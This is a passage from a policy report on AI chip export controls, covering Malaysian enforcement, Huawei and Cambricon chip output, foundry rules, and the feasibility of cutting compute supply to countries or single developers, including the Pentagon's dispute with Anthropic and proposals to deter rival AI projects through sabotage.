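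That argument is strongest when the company renting out the chips is American and Washington can give it orders. It is weaker for a company like Megaspeed, whose owners and data centres are abroad, and which officials suspected for two years before they blacklisted it. A licence system also lets officials approve rentals they can supervise. If BIS approves rentals from trustworthy providers and refuses the rest, the United States could keep some of this leverage.

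### Malaysia's position and enforcement so far

The rule relies on cooperation from other countries. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply. He also said that day that Malaysia was asking Washington to clarify the restrictions and looking into alleged re-exports of chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for more guidance for companies that had to apply for licences.

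By 1 December, Malaysia had told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host the seven blacklisted companies, lease capacity to them or do other business with them. But Johari told parliament that officials could not enforce the wider rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and that he had asked the United States for a list of importers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the names would help Malaysia track shipments in a public registry.

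This is strong evidence of a weakness in the earlier system, because Malaysia was already one of the main suspected routes to China. The new rule should help to fix it. Exporters now have to name most local buyers in licence applications and report any sales they make to American buyers, so BIS will have much of the information that Malaysia wants. If BIS shares it, Malaysian inspectors could check whether the chips are in the right buildings.

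Malaysia's cooperation has limits. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, would accept American conditions on American companies but not a ban on Chinese companies investing in Malaysia or making chips there for their own markets. He was talking mainly about chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November rule mostly concerns chips sent there. Still, a government that welcomes Chinese investment may be reluctant to check every local data centre for Chinese customers. But Malaysia also has reasons to cooperate, including 233 billion ringgit of semiconductor trade with the United States and a $15 billion Google project.

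The blacklisting of Megaspeed is the most visible enforcement step since the rule took effect, but BIS used an existing power, the Entity List, rather than § 744.24. The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to obtain new chips but does not disable those it already has. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences for their Chinese customers, so the first test of the rental control will be how many data centres apply, how many BIS approves and what happens to those that continue without a licence.

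## What can replace Nvidia chips

If a company cannot buy, smuggle or rent enough Nvidia chips, its two main substitutes are Chinese chips and algorithms that get more out of the chips it has. Chinese chips will probably remain scarce until at least 2030, but better algorithms could let a developer with a fifth of its rival's computing power match the rival's current models in less than a year.

### How good Chinese chips are and how many there are

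Huawei, the telecoms and phone company, is China's largest designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Cambricon, a smaller competitor in Beijing, began as an offshoot of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Epoch AI estimates both companies' sales.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip | Chips sold in 2025 | Computing power sold in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
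| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560 to 800 | 0.28 to 0.40 | About 200,000 | About 70,000 H100e |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500 to 1,600 | 0.76 to 0.81 | About 600,000 | About 460,000 H100e |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 | 0.26 | About 110,000 | About 29,000 H100e |

All three chips do more arithmetic than Nvidia's H20. But even the 910C does only about a third as much as a B200.

The speeds are uncertain. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit figure for the 910C, so it assumes twice the 16-bit speed. For the Siyuan 590, published figures imply a total processing performance between about 4,100 and 5,500, a range that includes the American licence threshold of 4,800.

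Huawei does not disclose its sales, so Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Epoch AI gives SemiAnalysis more weight because its work is more detailed. A Monte Carlo model produces a total of 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000.

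That range is probably too narrow. Bernstein's numbers would give only about 390,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips, which would be about 150,000 H100e even if they were all 910Cs. However, the department may have counted only chips made entirely by Chinese suppliers.

Cambricon's sales are easier to estimate because the company disclosed in its annual report that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips made for other devices, a number it estimates from their revenue. The remaining chips cost about $8,500 each on average. Matching the arithmetic of one H100 takes about four of them and costs about $33,000, compared with roughly $26,000 for an H100 outside China. That is still much less than the roughly $110,000 per chip that H200 servers cost in mainland China in October 2026.

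Huawei's output roughly tripled, from about 180,000 H100e in 2024 to about 530,000 in 2025. The two-year total of 710,000 H100e is close to Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. But the world's AI capacity also roughly tripled in 2025, so Huawei's growth did little to close the gap.

More recent figures are for the number of chips, not computing power. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports market shares from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives the underlying shipments. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China, up 86% in a year, and Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44%. If Huawei's chips had all been 910Cs, they would have added about 440,000 H100e in six months, but the actual mix may have been weaker or stronger. Nvidia's share is also hard to interpret.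 Very few H200s had reached China by July, so most of its 678,000 chips were presumably weaker.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve its chips, connect more of them together and refine its software, but think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. If Huawei doubled its output relative to Nvidia's every year, it would still take more than four and a half years to close a 25-fold gap.

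The shortage is visible in Huawei's flagship data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, that it has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. The campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment, nearly as much as Colossus 1 uses, so electricity does not seem to be the main obstacle. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's and do less work per unit of electricity.

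### Why factories and memory limit output

Huawei can design chips faster than its suppliers can make them. At an event in September 2026, it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

China's leading foundry, SMIC, makes the Siyuan 590 on a process roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometre one, which is several years old. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made at 7 nanometres, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres of silicon. The H100, made on a newer process, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres. A designer limited to the older process gets about a third fewer transistors from the same area, so it needs more silicon from a foundry that is already short of capacity.

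Huawei's past sales also overstate what Chinese factories can do alone. Epoch AI notes that Huawei relied on processors from TSMC and imported high-bandwidth memory until the United States tightened its controls. Shipments in 2026 may still include some of these stockpiled parts, and we cannot tell how many from sales figures.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may now be the tighter limit. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese memory maker yet produces HBM in volume, and that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei told prospective customers for the Ascend 960DT to find their own HBM, which suggests that Huawei doesn't have enough. Those customers will also struggle to get HBM, because the United States has restricted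 exports of it to China since December 2024.

Huawei is working on a way around the problem. Its researchers plan to present a custom HBM design at a conference in February 2027, with 4,096 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM4, the latest standard. More connections can make up for slower ones:

- 2,048 connections × 8 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second
- 4,096 connections × 4 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second

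With this design, Huawei could use slower memory chips and still deliver data as quickly. But it bonds five whole wafers together, so a fault in one layer can ruin the stack. A conference paper can show that the design works, but Huawei would still need a factory that could make millions of stacks with few faults.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

A Chinese designer could get around SMIC's limits by having TSMC or Samsung make its chips. Foundries use the same production lines for phone processors and AI chips, so an official cannot tell from the production line alone which kind a customer has ordered. The designer can also lie about how fast the chip is.

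The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was meant to make such lies harder to tell. BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the export limits, and a customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine it with others. Some contracts also stop foundries from examining a customer's design in detail.

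The January 2025 rule therefore relies on facts that are easier to check: the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. It presumes that a processor made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a controlled AI chip, so the foundry needs a licence to deliver it anywhere in the world. A foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is trustworthy. BIS approved 33 companies at the start, including Nvidia, Apple and Broadcom. It also authorises designers based in Taiwan and many allied countries if they have no Chinese parent and let the foundry report on them every quarter.
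- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same thing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, only designers that have applied can count as authorised, and only for 180 days.

In November 2026, BIS closed the second and third routes to many designers, as 이 (2026) explains in the South Korean newspaper ETNews (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). A designer can no longer use these routes if it or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or if it is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer must now qualify as a trusted designer, or the foundry must get a licence.

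The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia and splitting an AI chip into parts that each fall below the transistor threshold. Three processors with 29 billion transistors each would have 87 billion in total, more than an H100. A packaging company can count the transistors in the product it ships but may not know whether the customer plans to combine that product with others.

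The change also requires honest designers in Singapore to get BIS's approval even for modest chips, and Korean packaging companies may lose some business because of it. A front company based elsewhere could still use the old routes if it hid its Chinese owners. But if the rule works as intended, most Chinese designers will have to compete for manufacturing capacity at SMIC.

### Models trained and run on Chinese chips

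Developers have trained large models on Chinese chips, but apart from Zhipu, few have documented it. Huawei has published details of its own work. Its technical report on Pangu Ultra (2025) describes training a model with 135 billion weights on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run needed:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion = about 10^25 operations

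That is a tenth of the compute of a 10^26-operation training run. It is good evidence that Ascend chips can handle serious training, at least when Huawei's own engineers do the work. Outside developers have less experience with Huawei's software, and moving a model to it from Nvidia's takes a lot of work.

DeepSeek is a more important test because it competes with the best American developers. It trained V3 only on Nvidia chips. According to reports that Ríos and colleagues cite, it trained V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek has not disclosed in its model documentation how much of the training ran on each. Alibaba also reportedly uses both Nvidia's chips and its own.

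Chinese chips are already more useful for inference than for training. DeepSeek reportedly runs V4 for its customers on Huawei's Ascend 950, and charges much less than American companies for comparable models. DeepSeek may be accepting low profits or receiving subsidised capacity, so the low price does not prove that the chips are cheap to use. Outsiders might be able to check which chips it uses, because small rounding differences in a model's answers can identify the hardware.

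Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chips now make up more than half of the Chinese market, but frontier developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips. Using Ascend chips for inference can still free Nvidia chips for training.

### Better algorithms as a substitute

A developer can also make up for missing chips by getting the same result with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 6 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 a year from now.

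If a developer has a fifth of its rival's computing power, the time it needs to match the rival's current model is:

12 × ln 5 ÷ ln 6 = about 11 months

This assumes that the developer gets no more chips. If it also triples its training compute each year, as Epoch AI earlier estimated Chinese laboratories had been doing, its effective computing power grows 18-fold a year (6 × 3), and the delay falls to about seven months. At that rate, closing a 25-fold gap would take about 13 months.

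But the rival gains from the same methods. After 11 months of equal algorithmic progress, the denied buyer has reached the point where its rival started, and the gap between them is still fivefold. To close the gap, the denied buyer has to improve its algorithms faster than its rival does or obtain more chips.

The better-supplied developer may even improve faster. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But good methods spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, and a developer can train its model on a rival model's answers. A buyer denied chips can therefore benefit from experiments that it could not have run.

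Kaplan also wrote that algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent growth in ability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Chinese chips could handle a run of that size. If 30,000 Ascend 910Cs ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 120 days, they would perform:

30,000 × 800 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 10,368,000 seconds = about 10^26 operations

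Those chips would be only 5% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei sold in 2025. The calculation is optimistic about how well a cluster of that size would work, but if the chips ran at half the assumed speed, the training run would need only 10% of those sold. China's chip shortage therefore does not rule out a single frontier training run. It is more likely to limit how many experiments developers can run beforehand, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

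This evidence weakens the argument that export controls can keep buyers who are denied chips from ever training a model as good as today's best. Anthropic supports strict controls, so its statement that frontier models need less computing power than outsiders thought is not obviously self-serving.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, but China led in open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was the top open-weight model on 3 December on the Progress Index, which is run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Alibaba says its closed Qwen4-Max, launched in November, rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US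 Rivals*.

Comparisons of released models may understate the American lead, because the top American laboratories have stronger unreleased models. Test scores can also make a model look better than it is in everyday use, especially if its developer prepared it for the tests.

Supporters and critics of export controls can both cite a gap of a few months between American and Chinese AI models. Critics can say that years of controls have gained the United States very little time. Supporters can answer that Chinese developers might be level, or ahead, if they had been able to buy as many chips as they wanted. To decide between them, a researcher would have to know how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, which can't be worked out from the gap alone.

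Differences in talent, data and money also contribute to the gap. Chinese laboratories' training compute was already growing more slowly before the first chip controls in October 2022. Since then, Chinese developers have used stockpiled, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, so a small gap could reflect their continued access to these chips rather than show that the chips were unimportant.

Comparisons of the best models also leave out how widely each country can use them. If two developers have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that developer can run about ten times as many copies, to serve more customers or put more AI agents to work on its next model. A control could greatly affect this capacity while leaving the gap in test scores almost unchanged.

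## Whether supply can be cut for one country or one developer

Supply interdiction means using law, contract or force to keep a target from getting chips, their inputs or access to them. The target might be a country or a single frontier developer. Both use the same chips as many other customers, so a government that tries to cut one off may also hurt those customers, or the target may get its computing power from someone else.

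### Four places to cut supply

| Where the cut acts | Who can make it | What the target loses | Who else it hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, memory and packaging | A few manufacturers and the governments that regulate them | New chips, once existing stocks run out | Every buyer of the same chips |
| Shipment | Exporters and customs officers | New chips, except those it can smuggle | Few others, if officials know who the buyer is |
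| Cloud provider | The company that rents out the chips | The chips it rents from that company | Almost nobody |
| Data centre | The operator, the power supplier or an attacker | Every chip it uses in the building | Every other tenant |

Cutting off supply at the chip factory is hard to get around because few companies could replace the lost output. A cloud company can target a cutoff much more precisely, since it knows its customers and can disconnect one while serving the rest. But that customer can then go to a competitor.

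Whether it is a problem that a supply cut affects every developer depends on the purpose of the cut. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt all training runs above a certain size, in every country, through a combination of limits built into chips, registers of who holds them, and caps on production. A production cap suits that purpose well because it affects every developer, but for the same reason it would be a poor way to slow only China or only one company.

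### The suppliers that Nvidia, Google and Amazon share

A developer can choose between Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, but all three designers rely on much the same manufacturers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few of these manufacturers there are.

| Stage | Suppliers | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, a Dutch company | All |
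| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC | Almost all |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC | Dominant, with no alternative of similar scale or quality |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Almost all, since Huawei now ships some of its own |

Anthropic uses all three families of chip. This protects it if Nvidia raises its prices or Amazon's next design has a fault, but not if TSMC stops production. A shortage of memory would also affect all three designers, who would have to bid against one another for what was left.

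TSMC knows who designed a chip but often doesn't know who will use it. Nvidia sells the same product to hundreds of customers, so TSMC could not withhold chips from one of them without Nvidia's help. TSMC could refuse to make Google's TPUs, but that would hurt both Google and everyone who rents TPUs from it. A developer that used only Nvidia chips might even benefit from the spare factory capacity.

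A foundry can target China more selectively because Huawei designs its own chips and sells most of them to Chinese customers. If TSMC refuses Huawei's orders, few people outside China lose anything. But that refusal doesn't stop Nvidia chips from reaching China through a reseller.

An earthquake, blockade or war in Taiwan would disrupt chip supply for many countries and developers at once. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its factories are in Taiwan. In its stock market filing, SpaceX warned investors about geopolitical disruptions and natural disasters in chipmaking regions, Tom's Hardware reports. SpaceX also said it has no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers and buys each batch by purchase order.

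If TSMC stopped production, Huawei might suffer less than its American competitors, because its main foundry is in China. The world's stock of AI chips grew by about 13 million H100 equivalents in 2025, to about 20 million. Huawei sold about 530,000 that year, some of them with processors that TSMC had made earlier. Huawei could become one of the largest remaining sources of new AI chips if it kept producing after TSMC stopped. American developers would still have far more chips installed, but they would lose much of their advantage in new supply.

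### What a buyer keeps after a cut

Cutting off new chips stops a flow, but the buyer keeps its stock. How much that hurts depends on how fast everyone else's stock is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing power tripled in 2025. If a buyer would otherwise have grown at that rate, then after a cut:

share of the capacity it would have had = 1 ÷ 3^(years since the cut)

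Suppose the buyer owns 1.7 million H100e, which is as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

| Time since the cut | What it has | What it would have had | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 million H100e | 2.2 million | 76% |
| 6 months | 1.7 million H100e | 2.9 million | 58% |
| 12 months | 1.7 million H100e | 5.1 million | One third |
| 24 months | 1.7 million H100e | 15.3 million | One ninth |

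After two years, the buyer is far behind but can still do everything it could when the cut began. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 1.7 million H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 41 hours. The buyer can also keep improving its algorithms. This kind of cut can therefore help a country or developer stay ahead of a rival, but it is a poor way to take away an ability the rival already has.

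The effect is also slow. A threatened three-month embargo would leave the buyer with about three-quarters of the computing power it expected. If the buyer sees the embargo coming, it can stockpile chips to reduce that loss.

These figures depend on rapid growth, and an embargo would do less damage if the market grew more slowly. If installed capacity only doubled each year, the buyer would have half the capacity it expected after 12 months and a quarter after 24. Epoch AI doubts that today's growth can last many more years unless the economy grows much faster, because spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

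When a disruption stops new supply for everyone, developers keep the chips they have, and the richest can still get more by outbidding other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15 to 20% of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025. If production had stopped then, they could in principle have grown at least fivefold by taking over chips that other companies used for advertising, video recommendations or smaller models. A disaster in Taiwan might therefore hurt a university or a start-up sooner than frontier developers.

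All this assumes that the buyer owns its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so a cloud provider could cut off some of the chips they already use as well as their future supply. The most direct way to act against a single developer is therefore through its cloud provider.

### Cutting off one developer

When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote in a post that SpaceX could take back the capacity if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Musk did not say who would judge what counted as harm. Willison assumed that Musk would, and called the statement "a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic".

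It is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. The terms Willison later quoted from SpaceX's prospectus let either company leave on 90 days' notice and don't mention harm to humanity. In practice, the notice period gave SpaceX a similar power without requiring it to accuse Anthropic of anything. Under the enlarged deal, SpaceX could use that power no earlier than April 2027, if the notice period is still 90 days.

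Interchangeable chips make this threat easier to carry out. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could use the site for Grok or rent it to another customer. But removing the current tenant would lose SpaceX up to $3.1 billion a month until it found a new one, and would show future customers that SpaceX's owner might withdraw capacity over a disagreement.

Interchangeable chips also help the tenant. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e. If Anthropic's capacity grew fourfold in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely, it would reach about 4 million H100e by the end of the year, and losing Colossus 1 would reduce it by less than a tenth. The enlarged deal also covers chips elsewhere, so losing all of it would reduce capacity further. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said Anthropic had more room for error than a smaller laboratory because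 it had spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others.

The world also has plenty of computing power to replace such a loss. If the stock was 20 million H100e at the start of 2026 and tripling every year, it was growing by about 60,000 H100e a day, enough to match Colossus 1 every five days.

Other customers have already reserved most of the new capacity. Anthropic has reserved capacity too, committing to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Morningstar analyst also distinguished between capacity under contract and capacity that has power, permits and working machines. A developer that loses a site can sign a new contract within days and still wait months for the chips.

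A large block of chips is also expensive at short notice. Anthropic got Colossus 1 within a month because SpaceX had a finished building to spare, but Anthropic paid about three times as much per chip as OpenAI's figures imply for an H100e in 2025. Some of Anthropic's chips were faster than an H100, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but Epoch AI also thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

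Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's account, so it could afford a high price for replacement chips. A small developer with one provider and no cash reserve might not survive losing its site.

One provider can therefore hurt a large developer but probably can't stop it. Stopping it would require persuading or forcing all the main providers to refuse to supply it. They have little reason to agree among themselves to do this, because each could gain a very large contract by supplying the developer when the others refused. A government might be able to compel them.

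### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government issued an order that could have had this effect, although the underlying dispute was about military uses of Claude, not chips. Anthropic's terms barred the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

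On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Taken literally, the order covered the companies that supply Anthropic with computing power, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic if Hegseth got his way. He called the order "attempted corporate murder", according to Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026).

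The formal designations that followed were much narrower. The courts have since ruled on them under two different laws.

| Measure | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | All federal agencies' use of Anthropic's products | A California court ruled it unlawful retaliation in August |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Any business between Anthropic and military contractors | The government conceded that no statute allowed it, and the California court ruled it unlawful |
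| Designation under section 3252, a defence procurement law | Products for the department's national security systems | The California court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 procurement security law | Claude in the department's information systems, including contractors' use of it there | A Washington appeals court upheld it in September |

In the California ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that section 3252 does not let the defence secretary make all contractors stop working with a company. Congress wrote the law to stop adversaries from sabotaging sensitive military systems, and the judge found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

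The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. The decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the majority's reference to the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems "by the Department or its contractors". The ruling does not stop a contractor from selling computing power to Anthropic for unrelated work.

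On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The large cloud companies kept working with Anthropic after the designation. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded the company could continue working with Anthropic outside defence. Google and Amazon also continued to offer Claude to non-defence customers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

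Anthropic's supply of chips grew during the dispute. In April it signed deals with Amazon and Google to expand its capacity by several gigawatts, and added CoreWeave as a provider. In May it leased Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which launches satellites for the American military. The California court had already suspended Hegseth's order on 26 March, so these deals do not show what suppliers would have done if the order had remained in force.

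The order still did some damage before the court suspended it. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one business partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In describing the harm, the court mentioned worried customers and investors but no supplier that withdrew chips.

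A government may also be able to pressure suppliers without a legal order. The court noted that the Defense Department has wide discretion over whom it hires, and could enforce Hegseth's ban by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. A cloud company with billions of dollars in defence work might drop a customer to avoid that risk, and the customer would find the reason hard to prove. This pressure works best on the largest providers, which a frontier developer would also find hardest to replace.

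### Threatening a rival's AI projects

American courts and contracts offer no way to cut off a developer in a hostile country. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage the most dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

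The argument starts with a government that sees a rival close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The rival might dominate every other country if it succeeded and kept control of the AI, and everyone might suffer if it lost control. The government would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and strike the data centres as a last resort. If every major power expects this response, none gains by racing for sole control.

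Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the situation between the major powers to some extent, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make it more stable by stating in advance what they would respond to and how, building data centres away from cities, and distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

The proposal differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, so it only needs to be sure that enough of its weapons will survive. Under the AI proposal, a state has to detect a rival's project and disable it before it succeeds. If the state acts too late, the rival may already have the advantage the threat was meant to prevent.

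In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would struggle to see how close a rival was to superintelligence. Satellite images can't show a new algorithm, so a state could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one by mistake.

The evidence on finding data centres partly supports him. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research suggesting that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site of that size, running at 40% of its chips' peak speed, would need nearly ten months for a training run of 10^26 operations. The largest sites would be much harder to hide, so the objection is weaker if superintelligence requires hundreds of thousands of chips in one place.

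Ownership records help but leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to particular companies. It has identified the buildings for only about 15%, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Intelligence agencies presumably know more.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, raised a different problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Deterrence requires a limit that both sides recognise, and "close to superintelligence" is too vague and may come too late. AI improves in many small steps, so a government could always tell itself that its latest model was not the one its rival had warned about. A limit on the size of training runs would be clearer, but better algorithms would soon make it outdated.

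Sabotage also causes a shorter delay when a country's computing power is growing quickly. If a state's capacity triples every year and an attacker destroys a third of it, the state regains its old total in about four and a half months. If the attacker destroys half, recovery takes less than eight months. To prolong the delay, the attacker would have to keep attacking or also stop new chips from arriving. Copies of a model's weights could also survive in another building, so a training run might resume from its last saved version.

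Supporters can answer that an uncertain threat can still deter, because a government may hold back if it sees a serious chance of losing its best data centre and starting a wider conflict. A delay of a few months could also leave time for negotiation. But the same uncertainty could encourage a race to build hidden or heavily protected sites, and a state that expected an attack might rush to finish its project.

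### Shared data centres as targets

The proposal works best if each dangerous project has its own building, but rival developers often share sites or take over each other's. If a foreign government had disabled Colossus 1 in June 2026 to stop SpaceX from training Grok, it would have interrupted Claude's service to Anthropic's customers while Grok's training continued at Colossus 2. The site had been xAI's only a month earlier, and the building still looked the same from above.

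Large cloud sites are even worse targets because many tenants share them. One building might hold a frontier training run, a hospital's records and a shop's website. An attack would harm people with no part in the dispute, possibly including the attacker's own citizens or companies. This could make governments more reluctant to attack, which is good for peace but makes the threat of an attack less believable.

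A foreign data centre adds another country to the conflict. If the United States sabotaged a site in Malaysia to stop a Chinese tenant, it would also be attacking Malaysian property, and perhaps an American company's servers in the same building. Milder options include asking the host government to evict the tenant and refusing to sell the operator more chips. The November 2026 rental rule relies on this kind of pressure.

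Shared sites also make it easier to resume work after an attack. A developer that loses one cluster can move its customers' requests to rented chips elsewhere and use its remaining large cluster for training. The attacker then has to decide whether to also attack the new provider, which may be a neutral company. Each further attack involves more countries and businesses and does less damage to the original target.

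Governments could reduce these dangers by requiring developers to train their most advanced models at separate, declared sites. An attacker would then be less likely to hit hospitals by mistake, and inspectors would know where to look. But a developer that feared sabotage would have a reason to stay among ordinary tenants, because their presence protects it. Cloud companies would also lose money if they had to reserve a site for one customer when others would pay for the spare capacity.

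An agreement between rivals would allow a less violent form of interdiction. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which every AI chip sits in a monitored building, with inspectors on site and a single point from which the operator can cut the power. They regard a complete shutdown as the last resort if other checks fail. At a shared site, a shutdown would stop every tenant's work along with the forbidden training run. To stop only one tenant, the inspectors would need to know which chips it was using, and would probably have to get that from the cloud company.
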